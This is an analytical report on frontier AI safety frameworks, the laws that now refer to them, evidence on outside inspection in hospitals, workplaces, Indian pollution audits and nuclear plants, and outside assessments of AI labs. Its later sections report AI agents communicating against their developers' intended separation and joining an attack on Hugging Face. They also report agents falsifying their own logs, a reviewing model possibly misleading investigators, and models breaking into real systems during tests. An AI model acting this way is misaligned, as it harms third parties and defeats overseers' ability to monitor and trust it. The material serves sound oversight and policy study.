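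Karnofsky's reason is better. Companies that disclosed weak accounting controls under Sarbanes-Oxley tended to fare worse after a restatement than those that had kept quiet, and a lab that has promised to pause could similarly suffer for testing honestly. If that was the problem, Anthropic should now be more willing to say that its models are dangerous, and outsiders can watch for this. Kaplan's reason is about the drawbacks of keeping the promise. It is not evidence that the dangers had shrunk or that a pause would no longer help. Giving up the promise was a retreat, though it might still have been sensible, because a careful lab that stops may let a careless one take the lead.

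### Telling learning from retreat

Labs should revise their frameworks as they learn more, so a change is not a bad sign in itself. One way to judge a revision is to compare what the old and new rules would require for a real model. If the new rules allow something the old ones would have stopped, the lab should be able to say what it has learned about the danger that makes this acceptable.

xAI does badly on this test. SaferAI's researchers found that its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final version left them out. The final version did include a limit on dishonesty. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.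 xAI may have had a reasonable case for an exception, but it made that case only after it had a model that needed one.

OpenAI's revision looks better so far. In August the company tightened its practice before rewriting its framework, which it would not have done if it mainly wanted to escape a rule. The new framework could still be weaker than the old one, so it will be worth comparing the two when the new one appears.

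Even a well-explained change can turn out to be a mistake. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it listed the changes and gave reasons for many of them. One change was to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards. Fourteen months later, on-call staff responded to a security alert by letting a dangerous test continue. It is impossible to know whether drills would have prevented this, but they are meant to prepare staff to respond to alerts.

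OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safety requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must say so publicly, show that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other company. These conditions make it easier to notice when OpenAI weakens its safeguards. But SaferAI found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If every lab only has to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, the least careful lab in effect sets the standard for the rest.

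### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now refer to these frameworks. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarize them for lab staff.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies in full to companies that have trained a model with very large amounts of computing power and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outsiders and protect their models from theft. Violations, including false or misleading statements about compliance, carry a penalty of up to $1 million each.

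New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part on safety. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that covers four risks:

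- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over a model

The Code also has provisions on risk culture, which is similar to what other industries call safety culture. Signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep channels open for reporting concerns, and give risk teams enough resources. They must keep those teams independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. The provision on incentives is relevant to the pressure Karnofsky described, since staff whose bonus doesn't depend on a release will find it easier to report that a model is dangerous. Signatories can easily meet most of the other requirements on paper. To find out whether staff can challenge decisions in practice, the AI Office would have to ask for cases in which someone did and the decision changed.

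### Keeping a promise or promising less

SB 53 requires companies to keep the commitments in their safety frameworks but leaves them largely free to choose those commitments. Suppose a lab runs a certain safety test before 19 of its 20 releases. If it wrote in its framework that it "will" run the test before every release, it has broken the law once. If it wrote that it will run the test "where appropriate", it has probably not broken the law. The lab's lawyers will therefore prefer the vaguer wording.

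The law can also make companies more careful, but the fine alone is too small to have much effect. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annualized revenue in early 2026, which is roughly $1 million every 26 minutes. Investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity probably worry companies more.

Labs show signs of limiting what they can be held to. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher is a critic of the labs, but SaferAI's researchers also considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive, so they chose to score that one.

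OpenAI did something similar in May, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). It said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. One innocent explanation is that the two documents deal with harms of different sizes. Severe harm in the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while SB 53 covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore follow its own framework and still neglect a risk that the law covers.

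The writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to fix the right standards. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a law can name the risks a company must assess without specifying the tests. Naming risks in law seems to have led OpenAI to promise more on two of them. Its legal framework covers the same four risks as the EU Code, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had left out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as a separate category.

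### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project says OpenAI has already broken some of its promises. It made its first allegation in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

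OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which this one could not. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous", which Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disputed.

The text gives some support to both sides. The list of safeguards for High cyber capability includes protection against a misbehaving model in large-scale internal use and does not mention independence, but the description of the risk beside it does. The framework also accepts evidence that a model cannot act on its own as one argument that it is safe. OpenAI's reading is therefore possible, but the company admits that it has no definitive test for this kind of independence and relies on indirect measures. It used these to settle an unclear rule in its own favour, in a report it published with the model.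 Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

The second set of allegations, from September, is simpler. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it will give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of the four risks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and pointed to the test results it had published under the Preparedness Framework. Those results include no rating for loss of control, so they do not replace the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but it did not say so in its reply to Forlini.

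Official action has so far concentrated on the Hugging Face incident. In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was looking into the first allegation. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office later opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. Duball also mentions reports of a federal inquiry into several labs.

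California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its internal policies. It also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, the loss-of-control ratings were a serious omission.

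The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter to the case, because unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other laws. The state is asking for an injunction, which, unlike a $1 million fine under SB 53, could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

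## Inspection and accreditation in hospitals, factories and nuclear plants

For now, an AI lab mostly judges for itself whether it has followed its safety framework. Hospitals, factories and nuclear plants have had outside inspectors for decades. In a few cases researchers have tested inspection with random assignment, which provides better evidence than any available on Sarbanes-Oxley. Inspection reduced injuries in California and pollution in India, but hospital accreditation has a weaker record.

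### How an American hospital is accredited

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, pays only hospitals that meet its standards. A hospital can show that it meets them by passing a state agency's inspection, or by paying for accreditation from a private body that Medicare's administrators have approved. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) reports that about three quarters of hospitals pay for private accreditation. The Joint Commission, one of the accreditors, has more than 80% of that market.

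The standards cover matters such as infection control, medicines, the building and the hospital's leadership. Accreditors advise hospitals on how to prepare, and according to AcademyHealth, hospitals often train their staff in "survey readiness". The Joint Commission's inspectors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stay for about a week. In *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care*, Kato and Zikos describe a typical team as a nurse, a doctor, an administrator and often a building engineer. The inspectors pick a patient and trace that person's care from one department to the next, checking whether staff met the standards at each step. This is harder to prepare for than a review of files, because the hospital doesn't know which patient they will pick.

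A hospital has to correct the faults that accreditation inspectors find. If they are serious, it can lose its accreditation, which damages its reputation and can threaten its Medicare income. But Lam and colleagues point out that inspectors look mainly at whether the hospital has the right people, policies and procedures, and less at whether its patients do well. A hospital could therefore pass inspection by following procedures that help patients very little, which would be means-ends decoupling.

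### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

Lam and colleagues compared how patients fared in 3,337 accredited hospitals and in 1,063 hospitals that state agencies had inspected. They used records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 and over, admitted in 2014 for one of 15 common medical conditions or six kinds of surgery. They adjusted for patients' age, sex and other illnesses, and for the hospital's size, type and region.

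| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, but one favored accredited hospitals and the other favored unaccredited ones. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did about as well as those that used a rival accreditor. The researchers concluded that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality".

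That conclusion is a little too strong. If accreditation made no difference, a gap in medical deaths as large as this one would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Many researchers would call that significant, but Lam and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they were making several comparisons. Their estimate is compatible with a true difference of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. If the gap of 0.4 points is real and accreditation caused it, accreditation prevents one death for every 250 of these patients, which would be a substantial benefit.

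The study also compares inspection by private accreditors with inspection by the state, whose inspectors visit unannounced too. Its results therefore help show whether private accreditors do better than the state, but they provide almost no evidence of how a hospital would perform if nobody inspected it.

The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini raised a different objection in the bulletin of the American College of Surgeons. *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (Pellegrini, 2019) argues that the two groups of hospitals are too different to compare. Ninety-three percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with about a third of the Joint Commission-accredited ones. The Joint Commission group included 216 major teaching hospitals, and the state-inspected group had none. Big teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing records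 don't show how ill a patient was on arrival. Small hospitals also rarely perform four of the six operations, so the surgical result depends almost entirely on hip replacements.

Most of this is right. Statistical adjustment for size can't do much when one group contains hardly any large hospitals. But there is also a bias in the other direction. Ashish Jha, who co-wrote the study, told the Wall Street Journal that accredited hospitals tend to be richer (reprinted in Advisory Board, 2018). Richer hospitals might have fewer deaths with or without accreditation. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

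Pellegrini also weakens the argument by using the same data. Pellegrini applies the differences to more than 3 million patients and credits Joint Commission hospitals with 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. If the groups are too different for a valid comparison, that estimate is no better than the one it is meant to correct.

### Better scores for recommended care

Accreditation looks better when researchers measure what staff do. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) tracked how often 3,891 hospitals gave 16 kinds of recommended care, such as aspirin for heart attack patients on arrival, from 2004 to 2008. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission went from giving the recommended care 78% of the time to 93%, while other hospitals went from 74% to 87%. After adjustment for starting point, size and location,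 the accredited hospitals had improved by about 4 percentage points more. *Does accreditation mean better outcomes?* (2011) reports that in 2008, 84% of accredited hospitals gave recommended care more than 90% of the time, compared with 69% of the others.

Four of the five authors worked for the Joint Commission, but they used public data and acknowledged that accreditation might only be a marker of hospitals that were improving anyway. The scores are a bigger concern because they come from patients' records, and some of the largest gains were in items that staff can easily record without doing much, such as advice to stop smoking and discharge instructions. The Joint Commission also required its hospitals to submit these figures, although a low score did not count against accreditation. Some of the improvement could therefore be better record-keeping. However, accredited hospitals also improved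 more on giving aspirin, which is harder to fake.

Studies from other countries have conflicting results. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attack and stroke fell in South Korean hospitals after accreditation. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and possibly a rise in deaths. The Korean study compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, but treatment for heart attacks and strokes has been improving in many countries, so some fall was likely anyway. The Mexican study is more convincing because it used a comparison group, though the researchers could not explain the possible rise in deaths.

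Supporters of accreditation can cite many favourable studies, but the count adds little if the studies don't allow for self-selection. Pellegrini cites a Joint Commission review of 170 articles on accreditation and certification, of which 135 were favourable and four unfavourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, an independent review, includes 15 studies that reported better clinical outcomes and five that reported no benefit.

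### Fewer deaths while the inspectors are there

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoids the differences between hospitals by comparing patients admitted during the week of an inspection with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. It covers Medicare patients in 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012. The hospitals did not know when inspectors would come, so they couldn't have arranged to have healthier patients that week.

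Patients admitted during an inspection were less likely to die within 30 days. Healthcare Dive gives the rates as 7.03% in inspection weeks and 7.21% in other weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 patients. The difference was largest in major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. Admissions and length of stay did not change significantly.

This is some of the best evidence that inspection can save lives. Unlike most studies of formal controls, it meets the third test by showing a fall in harm against a fair comparison. The hospitals improved within days, which suggests they didn't need new equipment or more staff to do so.

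But the death rate went back up when the inspectors left. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, called a visit "an enormous fire drill", as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017). If a hospital performs better only during an inspection week every two or three years, its certificate is based on better care than almost all its patients receive. Staff at the São Paulo hospital similarly cleaned their hands far more often in front of an observer.

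The improvement also had little to do with what inspectors check. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers found no direct link to things like hospital-acquired infections, and thought that staff were just more alert. If so, patients benefited because staff were being watched, and the standards themselves may have contributed little.

The study measures only the extra effect of having inspectors in the building, so it can't show whether accreditation works overall. If the possibility of a surprise visit made a hospital somewhat safer all year, deaths would be lower in every week of the study, and comparing weeks with and without inspectors would miss that benefit.

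### Inspections chosen by lot

Safety inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. The workplaces they visit would probably have improved anyway, since their bad records may be partly due to chance. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that non-randomized comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate even after careful matching.

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which made their effect easier to measure. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs,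 wages or sales.

The inspections probably prevented injuries rather than teaching employers to hide them. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so hiding them would reduce the number of reported injuries much more than their total cost. Instead, the cost fell by more than the number.

These inspectors worked for the government and could fine employers and order them to remove hazards. The study can't separate the effects of the fines, the advice and having an expert walk round the building. It shows that a brief visit can reduce harm after the inspector has gone, which Barnett and colleagues did not find in hospitals. One possible reason is that a machine guard fitted because of an inspection stays in place after the visit, while staff gradually become less alert.

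### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence about private auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants must have a yearly environmental audit. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. The system had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

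Many of the audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particles in smoke were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had therefore probably not taken all the measurements.

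The researchers and the regulator then ran an experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more.

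Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut the most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or electricity, for plants far over the limit. It had cut off about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

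Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. They could measure pollution correctly and did so once accurate reports no longer lost them business, so the old system's failure was not mainly due to incompetent or unusually dishonest auditors.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and an auditor who faced checks but still needed the plant's business would have a reason to be lenient. The package didn't end false reporting, since readings just below the limit were still suspiciously common. But it worked well enough that the regulator began changing its rules, according to 3ie, an organization that evaluates development programmes.

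### Certificates for safety management

A study of workplace safety certificates suggests that an auditor can be useful even when the company pays it, though Gujarat might suggest otherwise. The certificates were for OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing safety at work that has since been replaced by ISO 45001. It required a company to have certain processes and procedures, but did not set a maximum injury rate. Companies hired certifiers to confirm that they met the standard. According to the theory that organizations adopt rules for show, this kind of control should produce symbolic compliance.

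Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official American injury data. They found that certified workplaces were already safer than comparable ones before certification, so a simple comparison would have overstated its effect. To account for this, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases serious enough for the worker to need a different job or lighter duties by 24%.

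This is good evidence that a largely procedural standard can reduce harm, though it is weaker than a randomized trial. A company might seek a certificate in the same year it hires a new safety manager or replaces old machinery, and the certificate would then appear to have caused all of the improvement. BSI, which sells certification, says the research was able to "conclusively prove" the benefit. That claim is too strong, especially as the study included only about 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI.

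A good average can also include companies that do very little. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* found a small group of certified companies that put considerably less effort into safety than companies with no certificate. Another small group was busy with safety processes but did little to prevent specific hazards, which the researchers thought might be window dressing. Buyers can reasonably expect certified suppliers to be safer on average, but can't assume that any particular one is.

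### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence as well as obey the government's. Within nine months of the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The fullest account of how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered it in 2011 as a model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two more on site, watching maintenance, operations and simulator exercises. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other utilities.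 INPO matched industry salaries so that it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. It discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and kept the grades from the public. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant problems bad enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO praised only the plants that got a 1.

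This seems to have got executives' attention. In 2010, Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was happening at the company's two nuclear reactors, but less clear about two of its coal-fired units (Claims Journal, 2010).

Poor grades also cost utilities money, because the mutual company that insured their plants could see the grades and charged better plants lower premiums. If a utility had left INPO, the insurer would probably have considered dropping it.

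INPO's most famous intervention was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors reported serious problems from 1984 onwards. Some staff were sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and kept up the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan to restart it, an INPO panel condemned the plan as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after INPO began reporting problems. To get this result, INPO needed a regulator with the power to close the plant.

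Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Utilities contribute according to how many reactors they own, and none of them can dismiss an inspector and hire a more lenient one, so the arrangement is closer to the central pool than to the old system in Gujarat. The utilities might still all prefer gentle inspections, but an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each has a strong reason to want the others inspected properly.

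### Why INPO's effect is hard to isolate

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. The oil spill commission reported fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in a measure of radiation exposure since the 1980s. It is much harder to say how much of this improvement INPO caused.

Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there is no group of American plants outside it for comparison. INPO's effect is also hard to isolate because the NRC changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and the accident itself gave utilities strong reason to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit and mentions several other industry bodies in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Because the grades are secret, researchers can't easily check whether plants with poor grades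 later had more trouble or improved faster.

Camacho (2026) notes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO was founded. Nuclear accidents are so rare, however, that this is weak evidence that INPO has made plants safer.

The US Navy offers a stronger before-and-after case. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine about every three years for reasons other than combat. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a strict system for certifying and auditing submarines. By 2011 it had lost no certified submarines, whereas at the old rate it would have lost about 16. Accidents had been common enough before 1963 that luck can't plausibly explain so large a change, though better designs and training may explain a good part of it.

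INPO may soon face a harder test. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government programme for new kinds of reactor, only one has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though several others said they might join later. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, which its chair has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. In 1991, GAO, Congress's audit agency, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. Relying more on INPO's evaluations now would be risky, since Peach Bottom suggests that INPO's influence depends partly on a strong regulator's backing.

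### When inspection changes outcomes

| Inspection | Advance warning? | Who pays | What a bad result can cost | Evidence of benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital accreditation | No, since 2006 | The hospital | Reputation and, rarely, Medicare income | Good for inspection weeks, weak otherwise |
| California safety inspections | No | The state | Fines and orders to fix hazards | Strong |
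| Gujarat's new audits | Only the repeat readings were a surprise | A central pool | Fines, closure, loss of power or water | Strong |
| OHSAS 18001 | Usually | The company | The certificate | Fairly good |
| INPO | Yes | All utilities jointly | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, executives' jobs | Suggestive |

The evidence most consistently supports **consequences** for poor performance. In Gujarat, the plants that faced the harshest penalties cut their pollution most. INPO could cause a utility to lose money and its executives to lose their jobs. But a penalty can be too severe to use. Revoking a hospital's accreditation might leave a town without a hospital, so hospitals may reasonably doubt that it will happen. INPO's graded ratings and premiums avoid this problem because a plant that does slightly worse can face a slightly larger penalty.

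An auditor's independence from the company matters most when an honest report would hurt the company. In Gujarat, auditors underreported pollution at the factories that chose and paid them. Independence isn't always necessary, since injuries fell at companies that paid their own certifiers. A company that wants to improve can learn from an auditor it pays, but outsiders who need to know whether a reluctant company is safe shouldn't let it choose the auditor.

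Surprise inspections stop staff from preparing in advance, but Barnett and colleagues found that staff can change their behavior for inspectors within days. Surprise may be most useful for checking the inspectors themselves. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, but the audit system still improved because the auditors didn't know which of their readings engineers would repeat. Inspections of financial auditors may work in a similar way.

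**Expertise** has the least direct evidence, because none of these studies compared skilled inspectors with unskilled ones. An inspector needs to understand a reactor to find much wrong with it. But Gujarat's auditors were qualified under the old system too, and they used their knowledge to make up plausible numbers.

The White House Accord does poorly by these standards. It calls for each AI company to hire its own auditor, carries no penalty, and has no plan for anyone to repeat the auditor's tests. The labs could adopt much of the Gujarat package without a law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

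An INPO for AI would be harder to build. The oil spill commission thought oil companies might resist a similar body because inspectors on loan from rivals could see their trade secrets, and because companies that cooperate on safety might face accusations of breaking competition law. It also noted that nuclear plants used a few well-known designs at fixed sites, while drilling technology kept changing. These difficulties all apply to AI labs, probably more strongly. But the Accord has only six signatories, few enough for their chief executives to meet and hear each other's grades.

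## Outside assessment of AI labs

Under the White House Accord, each AI company is to hire its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat used to do. But some labs had already let people or organizations they don't employ examine their models, safeguards or conduct. The best known of these outside assessors take no payment from the labs, publish the terms they work under, and have criticized the labs in print.

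Those terms vary a good deal. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the Hugging Face incident from inside OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, and the third works for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment for METR of Anthropic's own account of its risks. In November, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organizations work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for one of those organizations.

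| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (August) | METR on Anthropic's risk report (October) | Transluce at OpenAI (from December) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about June 26 to July 13, a period OpenAI chose | One section of a report that Anthropic wrote | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Payment | None, though OpenAI gave free use of a model, worth about $400,000 | METR's standard policy is to take none | None, though OpenAI pays for computing |
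| What assessors could see | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message entries, and nine researchers to interview | Only the internal version of the report | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| The company's power over publication | Could redact anything non-public | Could redact or veto | Can request redactions, and bars results on unreleased models |

### Six days at OpenAI

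OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but it then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The extra time let them see many more transcripts, which are records of what an agent thought and did. On their first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had accessed the main channel the agents used to message one another, which produced 1,196.

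The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one back to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on that channel. This is a sensible way to check a client's records because it can reveal missing ones. If OpenAI had kept to two days, the investigators would have drawn their conclusions from less than a quarter of the transcripts.

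They still had to trust OpenAI on some points. They couldn't search its systems themselves, and they relied on its word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. They couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

Many transcripts were also far too long to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, do much of the reading. According to Wijk and colleagues, it made errors that they were slow to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They were candid about this and could not have done the work in the time without AI, but relying on this model made them less independent.

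The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record, so the log did not match what they had done. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but an auditor who relies on logs now has to ask whether the models could have altered those logs.

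The investigation produced much less information about OpenAI as an organization. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them took on work that other agents assigned. The investigators couldn't follow this up because the agreement excluded training. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, and how good its remedies were. The period under investigation began about a month after the first warning sign. It included the June alert, but none of the seven questions covered why staff let the test continue. The public's knowledge of executives' role in the affair came from employees who talked to The New York Times.

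OpenAI could also comment on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's own report beforehand or checked its claims, but a reader could easily have taken their report as support for OpenAI's because the two came out together.

It is hard to find a change at OpenAI that the investigation caused. The company drew on it for its own report, but had announced most of its new monitoring a week earlier. The clearest effect was on access. OpenAI extended it from two days to six, which later assessors can cite as a precedent when they ask for more time.

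### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the chance of a catastrophe from its models is low. The August 2026 report made this argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

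This verdict is more worrying than "low risk" suggests. An argument that a model is too weak to do great harm has to be made again for each stronger model, whereas good safeguards might carry over, at least in part. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had already built a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the review "relatively lightweight", and it was based on a single document, but it still told outsiders something they could not have learned from what Anthropic published. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it, though METR made some minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

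METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in the spring on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It published its reviews of both the original and the expected revision, and told readers to start with the original. Other assessors should do the same, because a company that quietly fixes its report before publication leaves no evidence of how well it reasons when nobody is checking.

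Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides the best evidence that outside assessment changes what a lab knows. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the scan had missed, including a fourth break-in that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

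Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, and it did so because it had to prepare its records for somebody else. It might have found the missing transcripts eventually, but it had already announced the results of its search and had less reason to look again. The discovery was a substantive but modest gain from outside assessment.

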